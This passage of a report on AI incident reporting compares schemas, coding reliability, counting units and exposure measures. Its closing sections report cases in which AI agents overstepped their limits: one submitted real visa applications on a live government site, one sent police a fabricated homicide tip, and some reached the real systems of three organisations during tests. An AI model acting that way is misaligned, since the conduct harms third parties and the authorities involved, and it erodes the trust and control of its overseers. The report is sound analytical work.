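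Agarwal and Nene's schema offers four causes: AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related AI errors. A grid operator could choose one quickly, and a regulator could easily count the answers. However, "human-related AI errors" covers both design flaws and failures of oversight, and the list has no "other" option. The schema also limits the summary to 250 words, which leaves little room to explain a cause that doesn't fit the list well.

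The proposals also differ on severity. The infrastructure schema has four grades, illustrated with examples. A major nationwide outage is "critical" and a regional outage is "moderate". It is unclear from these examples whether a two-minute nationwide outage is worse than a two-day regional one. Dixon and Frase list seven factors, including how long the harm lasted, how many people it affected, whether it can be remedied and whether people could opt out of the system. They don't combine the factors into a score, and say that a severity scale needs further work.

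Seven factors take longer to fill in than one grade, but they are more useful later. If the chatbot gave the same bad advice for three weeks and only one customer fainted, a single grade could reflect either the one injury or the three weeks of risk. An analyst with the separate factors can grade the incident by either standard, and switch later, without going back to the company.

The most useful addition in the CSET brief may be a field for the safeguards already in place. Dixon and Frase took the idea from transport and healthcare, where reporting systems record the protective equipment and procedures in effect at the time. The OECD's nearest field covers actions taken. If the pharmacy required staff to check all dosage advice, and the night shift had stopped doing so, the OECD's form would have no specific place to record that.

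Other parts of the brief require too much. It includes an ethical impact assessment, using either a UNESCO tool or the OECD's AI principles. An investigator could do that analysis better than a company reporting its own failure, and including it fits badly with the aim of choosing components that are easy to use. The requirements are lighter for other reporters, however. Voluntary reporters would see the full list with optional answers, and members of the public would get a short form about the incident, the AI system and the circumstances.

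India has taken the infrastructure approach further. Agarwal worked at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body, when the schema appeared. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* described the centre's plan to record each incident's AI application, cause, location, sector and severity in a central database. In April 2026 the government gave notice of the centre's standard for such databases in The Gazette of India (2026). The standard's title closely matches the schema's. The notice itself creates no duty to report incidents.

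India is also promoting the idea abroad. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists an Indian proposal from June for a draft standard on AI incident databases in broadband cable networks (ITU, 2026). The proposal for ISO/IEC 25870 had warned that countries would develop "their own disparate frameworks". At least two sets of standards are now in development, one based on the OECD's list and the other on India's telecommunications work.

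Even the lists of harms differ between the OECD and the Indian researchers' schema. The OECD has a single category for economic and property harm, which the Indian schema splits in two. The Indian schema has a category for legal and regulatory harm, which the OECD lacks, but it omits the OECD's category for harm to the public interest. Merging the separate economic and property categories is easy, but splitting the OECD's combined category requires rereading the reports.

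### What a field needs

A field needs a definition that tells the reporter what to count. The CSET brief lacks a clear one for one of its seven severity factors, which it names "exposed population size" but describes as an estimate of the "adversely impacted stakeholders". If 40,000 customers used the faulty chatbot and 12 took a wrong dose, two reporters could both follow the form and enter different numbers, one 40,000 and the other 12.

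If a field calls for one answer, the software should accept only one. The OECD's severity field does not ensure this. The allowed answers should also be specific enough for the decisions people will base on them, because an analyst can merge two categories but can't split one without more information. This is a good reason to keep the version of an AI system in its own field, as Agarwal and Nene do. The OECD combines the version with the name in one optional text box, where many people will probably enter only the name.

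Reporters also need a way to say that they don't know. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies, and concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity, the extent of harm and technical details is unavoidable. None of the OECD's lists of answers includes "unknown". A reporter who can't yet judge the severity must guess or misuse "other", since the field is mandatory. The checkboxes are worse in one respect, because an empty box for training data could mean that the engineers ruled out the training data, that they never looked, or that the reporter was a customer who skipped the question. Offering "yes", "no" and "unknown" instead would separate the first case from the others.

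Even an expert may need to answer "unknown" when reporting an incident. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes an AI model that directs a mobile network's radio signals and was trained mainly on data from users along one diagonal path through an area. The operator's tests use data from the same path, so the model passes even though customers elsewhere get poor service. In the first week of complaints, the operator could truthfully report the bad service and the passed tests, but not the cause.

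The AIID's rule against writing "unknown" for a developer or deployer doesn't conflict with this, because its tags name parties and an "unknown" tag would treat hundreds of unrelated companies and criminals as one. In a closed list of severities or causes, "unknown" accurately records that the investigation hasn't established the answer. It can also give a company an easy way to avoid an awkward question. The remedy is to ask again later, and Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency that would investigate significant incidents and find what the first report could not contain.

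Finally, each record should carry the version number of the form. If a database added "psychological" to its harm types in 2027, a chart would show psychological harm rising from zero that year, although nobody could have chosen that type before. With a version number, an analyst can start the chart in 2027 or recode the older narratives. Version numbers will be needed for the same reason if countries move from the OECD's 29 fields to a longer ISO list.

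### What each mandatory field costs

Every mandatory field takes time to fill in, and some take research. If reporting is voluntary, people can avoid the work by not reporting. If the law requires a report, they will usually send one, but they may guess or give the vaguest answer the software accepts. A guess is more harmful than a blank because readers can't distinguish it from an informed answer.

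Most of the evidence on how staff react to long forms comes from hospitals. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting* found that 45.1% of the doctors in training surveyed named the time it takes as a barrier, making it the most common one. The figure was 52% among those who had filed a report and 39% among those who had not, so the complaint probably comes from experience with the process. Not knowing what to report came second, at 32.5%, and was more common among those who had never reported. Those doctors need a clear rule about which events count, and a better form wouldn't help them much. Which events count is one of the matters that ISO/IEC 25870 leaves out.

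Other studies also identify time and complexity as barriers to reporting. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, a literature review, found 110 mentions of the reporting process as a barrier. Time accounted for 29 of them and complexity for 28, ahead of a lack of anonymity or confidentiality with 22. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 30.3% of health professionals said that long and complex forms discouraged them, and 31.3% said that getting no feedback did. Shortening the form would therefore probably not be enough for people who think nobody reads their reports.

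Replacing the system doesn't necessarily help either. *Learning in radiation oncology* surveyed staff before and after their department adopted a new reporting system. The share who saw no barriers rose from 34% in 2019 to 43% in 2021, but the share who said that reporting takes too long also rose, from 31% to 35%, and it remained the biggest obstacle.

These figures reflect what people say puts them off, which is weaker evidence than counting the reports submitted with a shorter form. They don't show whether an eighth mandatory field would reduce reports by 1% or 20%. Simple before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. An intensive care unit described in *Major sources of critical incidents in intensive care* introduced a one-page form in 2002, with most of the space left for free text. It first ran a campaign encouraging staff to report, so any rise in reports could have come from the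 campaign. A convincing test would randomly assign different forms to similar reporters and compare the number of reports and the accuracy of the answers.

There are better figures on how often people skip individual fields, such as GAO's count of missing industry codes on currency transaction reports. But banks must file those reports however long the form is, so the count can't be used to estimate how many reports a long form deters.

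A form with more fields also doesn't necessarily let people say more. In *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of three South African public hospitals, staff called the incident form long and complicated, and said that busy colleagues often didn't report at all. Some also said it left too little space to describe what had happened, and a few attached an extra page. Designers who want to shorten such a form should cut the questions that reporters can't answer and keep the space for the description.

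## Sorting narratives into categories and counting them

A form that asks mainly for a written description is easy to fill in, but someone then has to read the descriptions and sort them into categories before anyone can count them. Doing this sorting, called coding, carefully takes several steps.

1. Decide what gets a label: every report, every incident or every person harmed.
2. Write a codebook, which defines each category and settles borderline cases, such as a customer who takes the pharmacy chatbot's double dose and feels nothing.
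3. Have two coders label the same sample without consulting each other.
4. Compare their labels and rewrite the rules that they read differently.
5. Code the remaining narratives, keep checking a sample, and record which version of the codebook applied.

If the coder is a language model, the codebook goes into the prompt, and recoding the narratives with new categories takes little effort. People apply two of the AIID's taxonomies, and a model applies the third.

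### Two taxonomies that people apply

CSET's AI Harm Taxonomy is meant to establish whether an incident involved harm from AI and what kind. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, four things must be present: an entity, a harm event or issue it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Annotators also answer fixed questions about details such as the sector, how autonomously the system operated and whether the event was a test under controlled conditions.

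The definition of harm affects the totals. Annotators placed 82 incidents in the information and communication sector, but only 59 of them met CSET's definition of AI harm, so a chart of the sector could correctly show either number.

The taxonomy separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. The pharmacy customer who fainted suffered tangible harm. If the chatbot gave less careful answers to people who wrote in broken English, the harm would be intangible, and an annotator might struggle to tell whether anyone had been harmed or could have been.

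Two annotators classify each incident independently. Colleagues then review the annotations, and a random selection gets a further quality check. In 2024 the taxonomy covered 214 of the AIID's more than 750 incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gives no agreement figure for the taxonomy. It reports that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the work. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which tested a taxonomy of AI security incidents, also found the largest disagreement in the fields on harm. Two of its three coders had much less background in the subject than the third, so training might have helped.

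The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers what a system was for, how its developers built it and what went wrong technically. News articles usually reveal the system's goal but seldom the technical failure. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) therefore presents a procedure for recording the evidence and guesswork behind each label. The annotator highlights a passage in a report, links it to a label such as "distributional bias", marks the label "known" or "potential", and explains the choice in a comment. If the article says little about the technology, the annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as other translation failures, and uses them with expert knowledge to infer likely methods and causes.

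In the first 41 incidents, 51.3% of the labels were "potential". The share among causes was probably higher, since that figure includes the goals, which are nearly always known. An analyst can leave potential labels out of a count, and an editor can upgrade one if better evidence appears. However, using earlier incidents as clues can make a cause look more common than it is. If annotators have blamed distributional bias for five face-recognition failures, the next annotator may be quicker to suspect it in the sixth.

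The GMF taxonomy covered 188 incidents in 2024. Neither paper reports how often two annotators chose the same label. The taxonomy also doesn't suit every incident. For example, a deepfake used for fraud may come from a system that worked as its developers intended, so there is no technical failure to classify.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of reports to which two coders give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

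kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 200 reports and decide whether each describes physical harm. Each coder says yes to 60 reports, and both say yes to 45. Each therefore says yes to 15 reports that the other rejects, and both say no to the remaining 125. They agree on 45 + 125 = 170 of the 200 reports, a proportion of 0.85.

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each still said yes to 30% of the reports but picked them at random. Both would say yes to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the reports and no to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so they would agree on 0.58. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. The coders achieved a little under two-thirds of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

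A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". For ordered categories such as severity, a weighted version penalises confusing "minor" with "fatal" more than confusing "minor" with "serious".

A high kappa is harder to reach for rare categories. If each coder says yes to only 10 of the 200 reports, and five of those are the same for both, they agree on 95% of the reports, but kappa is only 0.47. A high percentage can therefore hide poor agreement about the cases someone wants to find.

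Small samples also make kappa uncertain. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents, and could measure only 17 of the 20 risks. The weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Since the interval includes zero, the two rankings may agree only by chance.

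Kappa measures consistency, so two coders who share the same misunderstanding can score 1.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents by type of risk, cause, severity of harm and risk level under the EU's AI Act. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes two calls to the model for each incident. In the first, the model reads the reports, summarises the incident, identifies the harms and assigns the risk and cause categories. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm from the structured list of harms alone. Mylius separated the calls after finding that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings.

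The separation should keep an article's angry tone from making a minor injury look serious, but the second call can't recover anything the first one missed or misstated. Results from a different project suggest that such errors matter. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a model to extract responses to incidents from news articles, and another model judged 86.7% of a sample of 375 extracted statements faithful to the source. Most of the unfaithful ones had dropped the article's hedging or attribution, so an action that a company only claimed to have taken could be recorded as fact.

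The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, nearly the whole database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The model stores a short justification for every decision, so readers can see why an incident has its label. The tracker's maintainers have also expanded the severity scale from ten types of harm to thirteen, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. People coding by hand would need months to reread the old incidents for these three categories.

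There is less evidence on accuracy. Mylius's spot-checks in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reported a pilot in which two experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents. The weighted kappa between the experts was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the AI Act's risk levels. Several models scored at least 0.31 on severity against the labels the experts agreed on after discussion, but four of the eight scored below zero on the risk levels.

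The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their ratings under the AI Act and suggest five clarifications to the prompt. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on every taxonomy. But the researchers tested the new prompt on the same ten incidents they had used to find the problems, so it might do worse on others. They plan a larger study with incidents held back for testing.

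The human benchmark is also lenient. The models were scored against a consensus that two experts reached through discussion, while the benchmark was how often those experts agreed with each other before discussing. Each expert would probably agree more often with the consensus than with the other expert. For severity, the benchmark was also low, at only 0.31.

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) likewise refined a prompt and retested it on the same 100 incidents. Kappa between the model's labels and the researchers' agreed labels rose from 0.76 to 0.97, above the 0.89 between the two researchers. The higher score is good evidence that the prompt now fits those 100 incidents, but weaker evidence that it fits the other incidents.

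Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, make the best recent case for using a model to code incidents. They wrote the codebook first, then had Claude Opus 5.5 code 9,001 incidents and give a supporting quotation and an explanation for every label. Its kappa against a human coder was 0.92 on 100 incidents. They also compared it with a smaller model over three runs, and kappa was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, which has 24 options, but only 0.66 to 0.84 for the organisation that deployed the system. The deployer is a factual question, but it was harder to code consistently than the type of risk, perhaps because articles are often vague about who ran the system.

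| | CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | Goals, Methods and Failures | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Two people, then peer review | People with technical expertise | A language model |
| Incidents covered | 214 (2024) | 188 (2024) | 1,600 (2026) |
| Reported agreement | No kappa; variation reduced but not removed | No kappa; 51.3% of early labels were only "potential" | Two experts: 0.31 on severity, 0.56 on AI Act risk level. Best model at least equal to them on ten incidents after prompt changes |

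### How coding errors change a total

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports describe a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. A coder has 80% *sensitivity*, which means finding 80% of the true cases, and 95% *specificity*, which means rejecting 95% of the others. The coder finds 40 of the 50 true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the remaining 950, or about 48. More than half of the roughly 88 flagged reports are therefore false positives.

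This coder labels 94% of the reports correctly but overstates the category's total by 75%. Because the category is rare, a small error rate among the many other reports produces more false positives than the coder finds true positives.

These errors also distort trends. If the true cases doubled to 100 the next year, the coder would correctly flag 80 of them and wrongly flag 45 others, for a total of 125, so the count would rise by only 43%.

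An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total by subtracting the false alarms expected if no report were a true case (5% of 1,000) and dividing by the difference between the flagging rates for true cases and other reports. This gives (87.5 − 50) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 50. The correction is sensitive to errors in those rates. If the analyst used a specificity of 93% instead of 95%, the estimate would be 24. Estimating specificity that precisely takes a hand-checked sample much larger than ten incidents.

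Having a person read every report the model flagged is often simpler. It removes the false alarms, and reading 88 reports is much less work than reading 1,000. It doesn't find the ten cases the model missed, so someone also needs to check a sample of the rejected reports.

Errors can also cancel out in a total. In the kappa example, each coder found 60 reports of physical harm, although they disagreed about 30 reports. Someone who wanted only the total would have noticed no problem, but someone studying the cases would have received a different set from each coder.

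### What one unit stands for

Even with perfect labels, a database's editors have to decide what to count. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gives twelve customers the same wrong dose and three newspapers cover the story. The editors could count three reports, one incident or twelve people harmed. Each total has a use, but a chart that switched between them would be meaningless.

McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed another unit, the *variant*, for failures that repeat. A variant is an incident that shares its causes and AI system with a known incident and produces similar harm. Their example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If someone reported every time the system misidentified a Palestinian, editors could not research and write up each case, but they could attach it to the first as a variant. Its identifier would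 combine the database's name, the incident number and a variant number, as in AIID:2000.12, so that people could still cite the individual event.

The definition requires knowing that the causes are the same, which news reports often don't establish. *Lessons for Editors* notes that articles and investigations may group crashes of one car model without enough technical detail to tell them apart. It also describes cases with no obvious boundaries, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record one long incident or one for every family, and it is unclear when the harm started or ended.

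Studies that pool databases have to make the same choice. Popchanovska and colleagues analysed 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and kept separate entries for an event that appeared in more than one of them. Allmendinger and colleagues later used the same three sources, which had grown by then. They screened the monitor's records for actual harm, merged duplicates and treated later lawsuits as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 incidents, a figure similar to the earlier 9,705, which was a count of entries and included duplicates.

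### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how much the choice of unit can change a result. They begin with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. One of their case studies covers conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

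A language model searched the AIID and found two matching entries in 2024 and twelve in 2025. It estimated that the 2024 entries described 2 harms in total and the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025.

Both entries from 2024 were about the suicide of one person. Of the twelve from 2025, six were about individuals and three were about safety tests that had produced harmful answers. The other three were *composite narratives*, which describe a pattern instead of a single event. Two of these account for almost all of the huge increase: a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms. The increase therefore reflects what two organisations or groups of researchers chose to publish in 2025. Users who show signs of suicidal thoughts have also not necessarily received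 harmful answers, so part of the total may not be relevant to the question.

The OECD's monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composite narratives and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The increase is roughly tenfold by the first count and threefold by the second. Neither count is strong evidence of a trend, and the researchers' procedure is to report no trend when either period has fewer than three full matches.

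The language model doesn't seem to be the main problem. On the chatbot question, its average kappa with four human raters was 0.81, compared with 0.68 among the raters themselves, although one perfect score may have come from a rater seeing the model's labels. On a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles, the model was worse than people at recognising the relevant event, with 0.51 against 0.80.

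Mengesha and colleagues used the databases only to set a minimum and built their main estimate from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that rate to US users of all chatbots and estimated about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They assumed that 60% of the responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. These assumptions gave an estimate of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, though the share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to about 33%.

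The fall depends entirely on the assumed percentages, which come from OpenAI's tests of its own models on challenging conversations. The researchers applied these percentages to every other company's chatbots, so if those chatbots improved more slowly, the true fall was smaller. The researchers report medium confidence. Their model assigns a 58.6% probability that use grew while harm per use fell, and a 31.6% probability that the data can't support a classification.

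### Dividing by exposure

A count of incidents can rise because a system became more dangerous or because more people used it. To tell these apart, an analyst needs a measure of *exposure*, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur.

Road safety researchers can divide crash counts by distance driven. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant crashes of automated vehicles in US federal records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 distance is extrapolated from industry figures, but the crash rate still fell unless that estimate is far too high.

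*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) used a rougher denominator, an index of AI use, and found that it was growing substantially faster than an index of incidents under a wide range of assumptions. The incident index combines harms that happened, misuse that companies stopped and allegations in lawsuits, so it can't be used to calculate a rate for any one of them.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow from disease surveillance, where health agencies must act on incomplete case counts. They correct incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention, then place each type of incident in one of six phases. In order, the phases are no recorded occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic without effective controls, endemic but mitigated, and rare and mitigated. Each phase calls for a different response, such as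 early-warning monitoring for a rare harm or audits for an established one.

The statistical method was tested on autonomous vehicles because California requires companies testing these vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't produce a significant one. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.062.

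News coverage explains some of the mismatch, but the sources also seem to cover different events. The AIID incidents in the study include Teslas under human supervision and some vehicles outside California, which the state's records of autonomous testing don't cover. A fairer comparison would first limit both sources to the same kind of event.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one source. To illustrate this, they read the AIID's reports and picked out Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. These events mark important changes in how many vehicles were on the road. But the researchers had already analysed California's data, so the exercise doesn't show that a panel without that data would choose the same dates.

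Their second case, deepfakes, has no official denominator, so they used the number of stars that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. With that adjustment, the risk rises sharply in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surges. But stars reflect interest among programmers, and a fraudster can use a tool without starring it. The researchers also used their judgement to label the final phase. The six-phase rules classified it as "endemic and mitigated", but they changed it to "unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level.

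### What later coding can supply

Coding narratives later can supply most of the categories people want from a fixed form. Allmendinger and colleagues applied one list of 24 risk types to three databases that each had their own fields, and the tracker can apply new types of harm to incidents from years ago. A reporter who ticks a box for "type of harm" is also coding, usually without training or a second coder to catch mistakes. Nobody measures agreement between these reporters, and there is little reason to assume that thousands of them, each classifying one event, will be more consistent than a model that classifies every event.

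Coding can't supply facts that the narrative leaves out. Allmendinger and colleagues needed to know when harm began for 1,901 incidents that they compared with company filings. The records gave a start date for 1,036, so the researchers used the date under which the database listed the incident for the other 865. A date field on the original form might have captured the missing dates, but a better model would not have found them. The same applies to the deployer, the version of the system and the number of people harmed, which an analyst needs to choose what to count and count it consistently. Gaps in such fields can also create a false trend. If the share of reports with a severity rating rises from 60% to 90%, the number of recorded severe cases can grow by half even though the actual number stays the same.

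Data on exposure, meaning how much a system is used, usually has to come from a source other than the incident reports. A customer who took the wrong dose doesn't know how many people asked the pharmacy chain's chatbot about their pills that month, but the chain does. It could report that number once a year, whether or not anything went wrong, as autonomous vehicle companies in California do with their mileage.

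## What is lost when an unforeseen failure must fit the form

In May and August 2026, an AI model made by Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live website of the US State Department. Its task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised.

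Few people designing an incident form would have listed this among the possible answers. A form can lose such an event, or part of it, in six ways:

1. Nobody reports the event, because it doesn't meet the definition of an incident.
2. The reporter picks the nearest category, although it fits badly.
3. The reporter picks "other", and nobody reads the reports filed there.
4. The form has no field for the cause.
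5. One event becomes several records, or several events become one.
6. The record exists, but a researcher who needs it years later doesn't know which category to search.

A missing report does the most damage, because an editor can correct a wrong category from a good description but can't correct a record that doesn't exist. On a related point, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a database can usefully apply several taxonomies at once, but that countries must eventually reconcile their definitions of an incident, because those definitions determine what people are obliged to do.

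### Whether anyone would report the visa applications

Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident must lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of certain rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Twenty unprocessed applications don't seem to have done any of these. The OECD's reporting framework also accepts hazards, and the applications could still be one, but then the reporter has to think of a harm that could plausibly have followed. One reporter might worry that a model could apply in a real person's name and spoil that person's next application, while another might find this far-fetched and send nothing.

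Other databases would handle the case differently. AIAAIC's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, covers an event that "becomes public" and "causes or potentially causes harm", so the applications could have qualified only after Anthropic disclosed them. The AIID accepts a near miss if something outside the system prevented the harm. An editor could conclude that the department's staff prevented it by not processing the forms, or that the model's incomplete answers had made the applications harmless anyway. Many legal definitions exclude events without serious harm, but new US federal guidance has a category, the "control incident", that seems to fit.

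The public knows about the case because Anthropic chose to publish it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of an effort to report on model behaviour more often. The company judged that the cases in it had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had disclosed earlier in the year. A company whose rule was to report only harmful events could have left all of them out.

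Unforeseen events are also hard to detect, since engineers usually set up automatic alerts for problems they expect. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The figure doesn't show how many of those incidents were of a new kind, but it suggests that a reporting system fed only by alerts would miss many incidents. In the visa case, the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and Anthropic told officials in early October after reviewing transcripts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

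### The visa case in the OECD's fields

Suppose Anthropic had reported the case on a form with the OECD's 29 fields. The table gives plausible answers for the fields most relevant to what happened, though another reporter could reasonably answer several of them differently.

| Field | Plausible answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| First known occurrence | A date in May 2026 | The 19 applications in August, and when anyone noticed |
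| Severity (mandatory) | "Hazard" | That the model had already submitted real forms |
| Harm type (mandatory) | Harm to the public interest | That no actual harm is known |
| Quantification of harm | No suitable option | The number 20 |
| How the AI system is related to the incident (mandatory) | The system caused it, perhaps with human error | The practice form that failed to load, unless the reporter adds it in words |
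| Unintended or wrongful use | Ticked | That the model, and not its user, departed from the intended use |
| Link to the AI model | Ticked, with a short answer | Most of the sequence that led to the live site |
| Link to training data | Empty | Whether anyone had checked |
| Maximum autonomy level | A high level | The limit that the model should have observed |
| Industry | Government, technology or both | Which one ran the model and which one received the forms |

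Few of these answers are wrong, and an analyst could use them to count hazards involving highly autonomous systems and government services. But someone who saw only the fields might think that a member of the public had used an AI agent to flood the visa system, or that a government chatbot had malfunctioned.

The description is the one mandatory field with room for the whole story:

- Anthropic's test called for a practice copy of the form.
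- The practice copy failed to load.
- The model found the live site and carried on there.
- It submitted one application in May and 19 in August.
- The applications were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them.

The optional field for steps to reproduce the incident could also hold the first three facts. An engineer would need these most, because they suggest a specific test, which is to break the practice page and see what the model does next.

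The field for actions taken would preserve more than most of the others, since it accepts text as well as choices. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, submitters from the organisation that developed or deployed the system can use it to explain how they stopped or reduced the problem. Anthropic could record there that it had notified each agency and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

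The number of reports to send is also unclear. The OECD's definition covers a "series of events", so one report could include all 20 applications. But if somebody had noticed the first application in May, they would probably have reported it alone, and the 19 in August would have become a second report. A chart could correctly show one, two or twenty hazards, depending on when people noticed the applications and how they grouped them.

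### Causes without a field

Another case in Anthropic's report has almost the same field entries but a different cause. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its task was to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page did not describe the perpetrator.

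Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The false tip therefore resulted partly from a gap in the instructions, and the visa applications partly from a broken practice page.

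None of the OECD's checkboxes covers the instructions or the environment the system was working in. A reporter would probably tick the box for the AI model in both cases, and an analyst would see two model failures affecting government. Cutting off live internet access would have prevented both. But a company that needs its agents to use the live web has to fix the wording of the instructions in one case and what the agent does when a page won't load in the other.

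The OECD's form also has no field for the delay in notification, which the police objected to most. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the department in early October, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The form's only date field is for the first known occurrence, so an analyst would have to read every description to calculate how long incidents go unnoticed or how long companies wait before telling the people affected.

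The known cause of an incident can also change after someone has classified it. During cybersecurity tests between April and July 2026, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. A record in the OECD's monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the access to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The OECD's definition lists "development", "use" and "malfunction", and "malfunction" was a reasonable choice on the early evidence.

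In a further assessment published in September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also added a fourth incident, from January. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set from runs that also had internet access, which staff found while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. A record based on the first announcement therefore has the wrong number of incidents, the wrong starting month and only part of the cause. Because of the monitor's four-day limit on adding articles, the correction probably went into a separate record, if it was recorded at all.

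### Events without clear boundaries

Some events fit badly because a typical form is designed for one event, with a date, a cause and identifiable victims. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes four difficulties that the database's editors keep meeting: uncertain timing, repetition, harm spread across society, and facts that nobody can establish. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, with its false accusations of fraud, arguably involves all four.

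The incident's start date is uncertain because nobody has established exactly when the discriminatory parts of the algorithm began to affect decisions. Its end date is also unclear because the harm continued after the accusations stopped. The accusations left families with severe financial burdens, and the authorities took many children into foster care. An editor who has to enter one date reduces years of harm to a single point on a chart. If the software changed during those years, anyone classifying the technical cause also has to choose which version to describe.

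Ongoing disinformation campaigns create the same problem. The AIID has a separate record for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, because that video received enough coverage. It covers other Russian campaigns in broad records, partly because journalists had merged the individual episodes into a larger story. The number of records therefore depends partly on how journalists chose to write about a campaign.

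When similar harm happens to many people, a database can record it as one incident or as many. A single record of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal hides how many families suffered, but a separate record for each family could make the scandal dominate the statistics. Chatbots make this choice more common, because one with millions of users can affect thousands of them in nearly the same way even if it rarely gives a harmful false answer.

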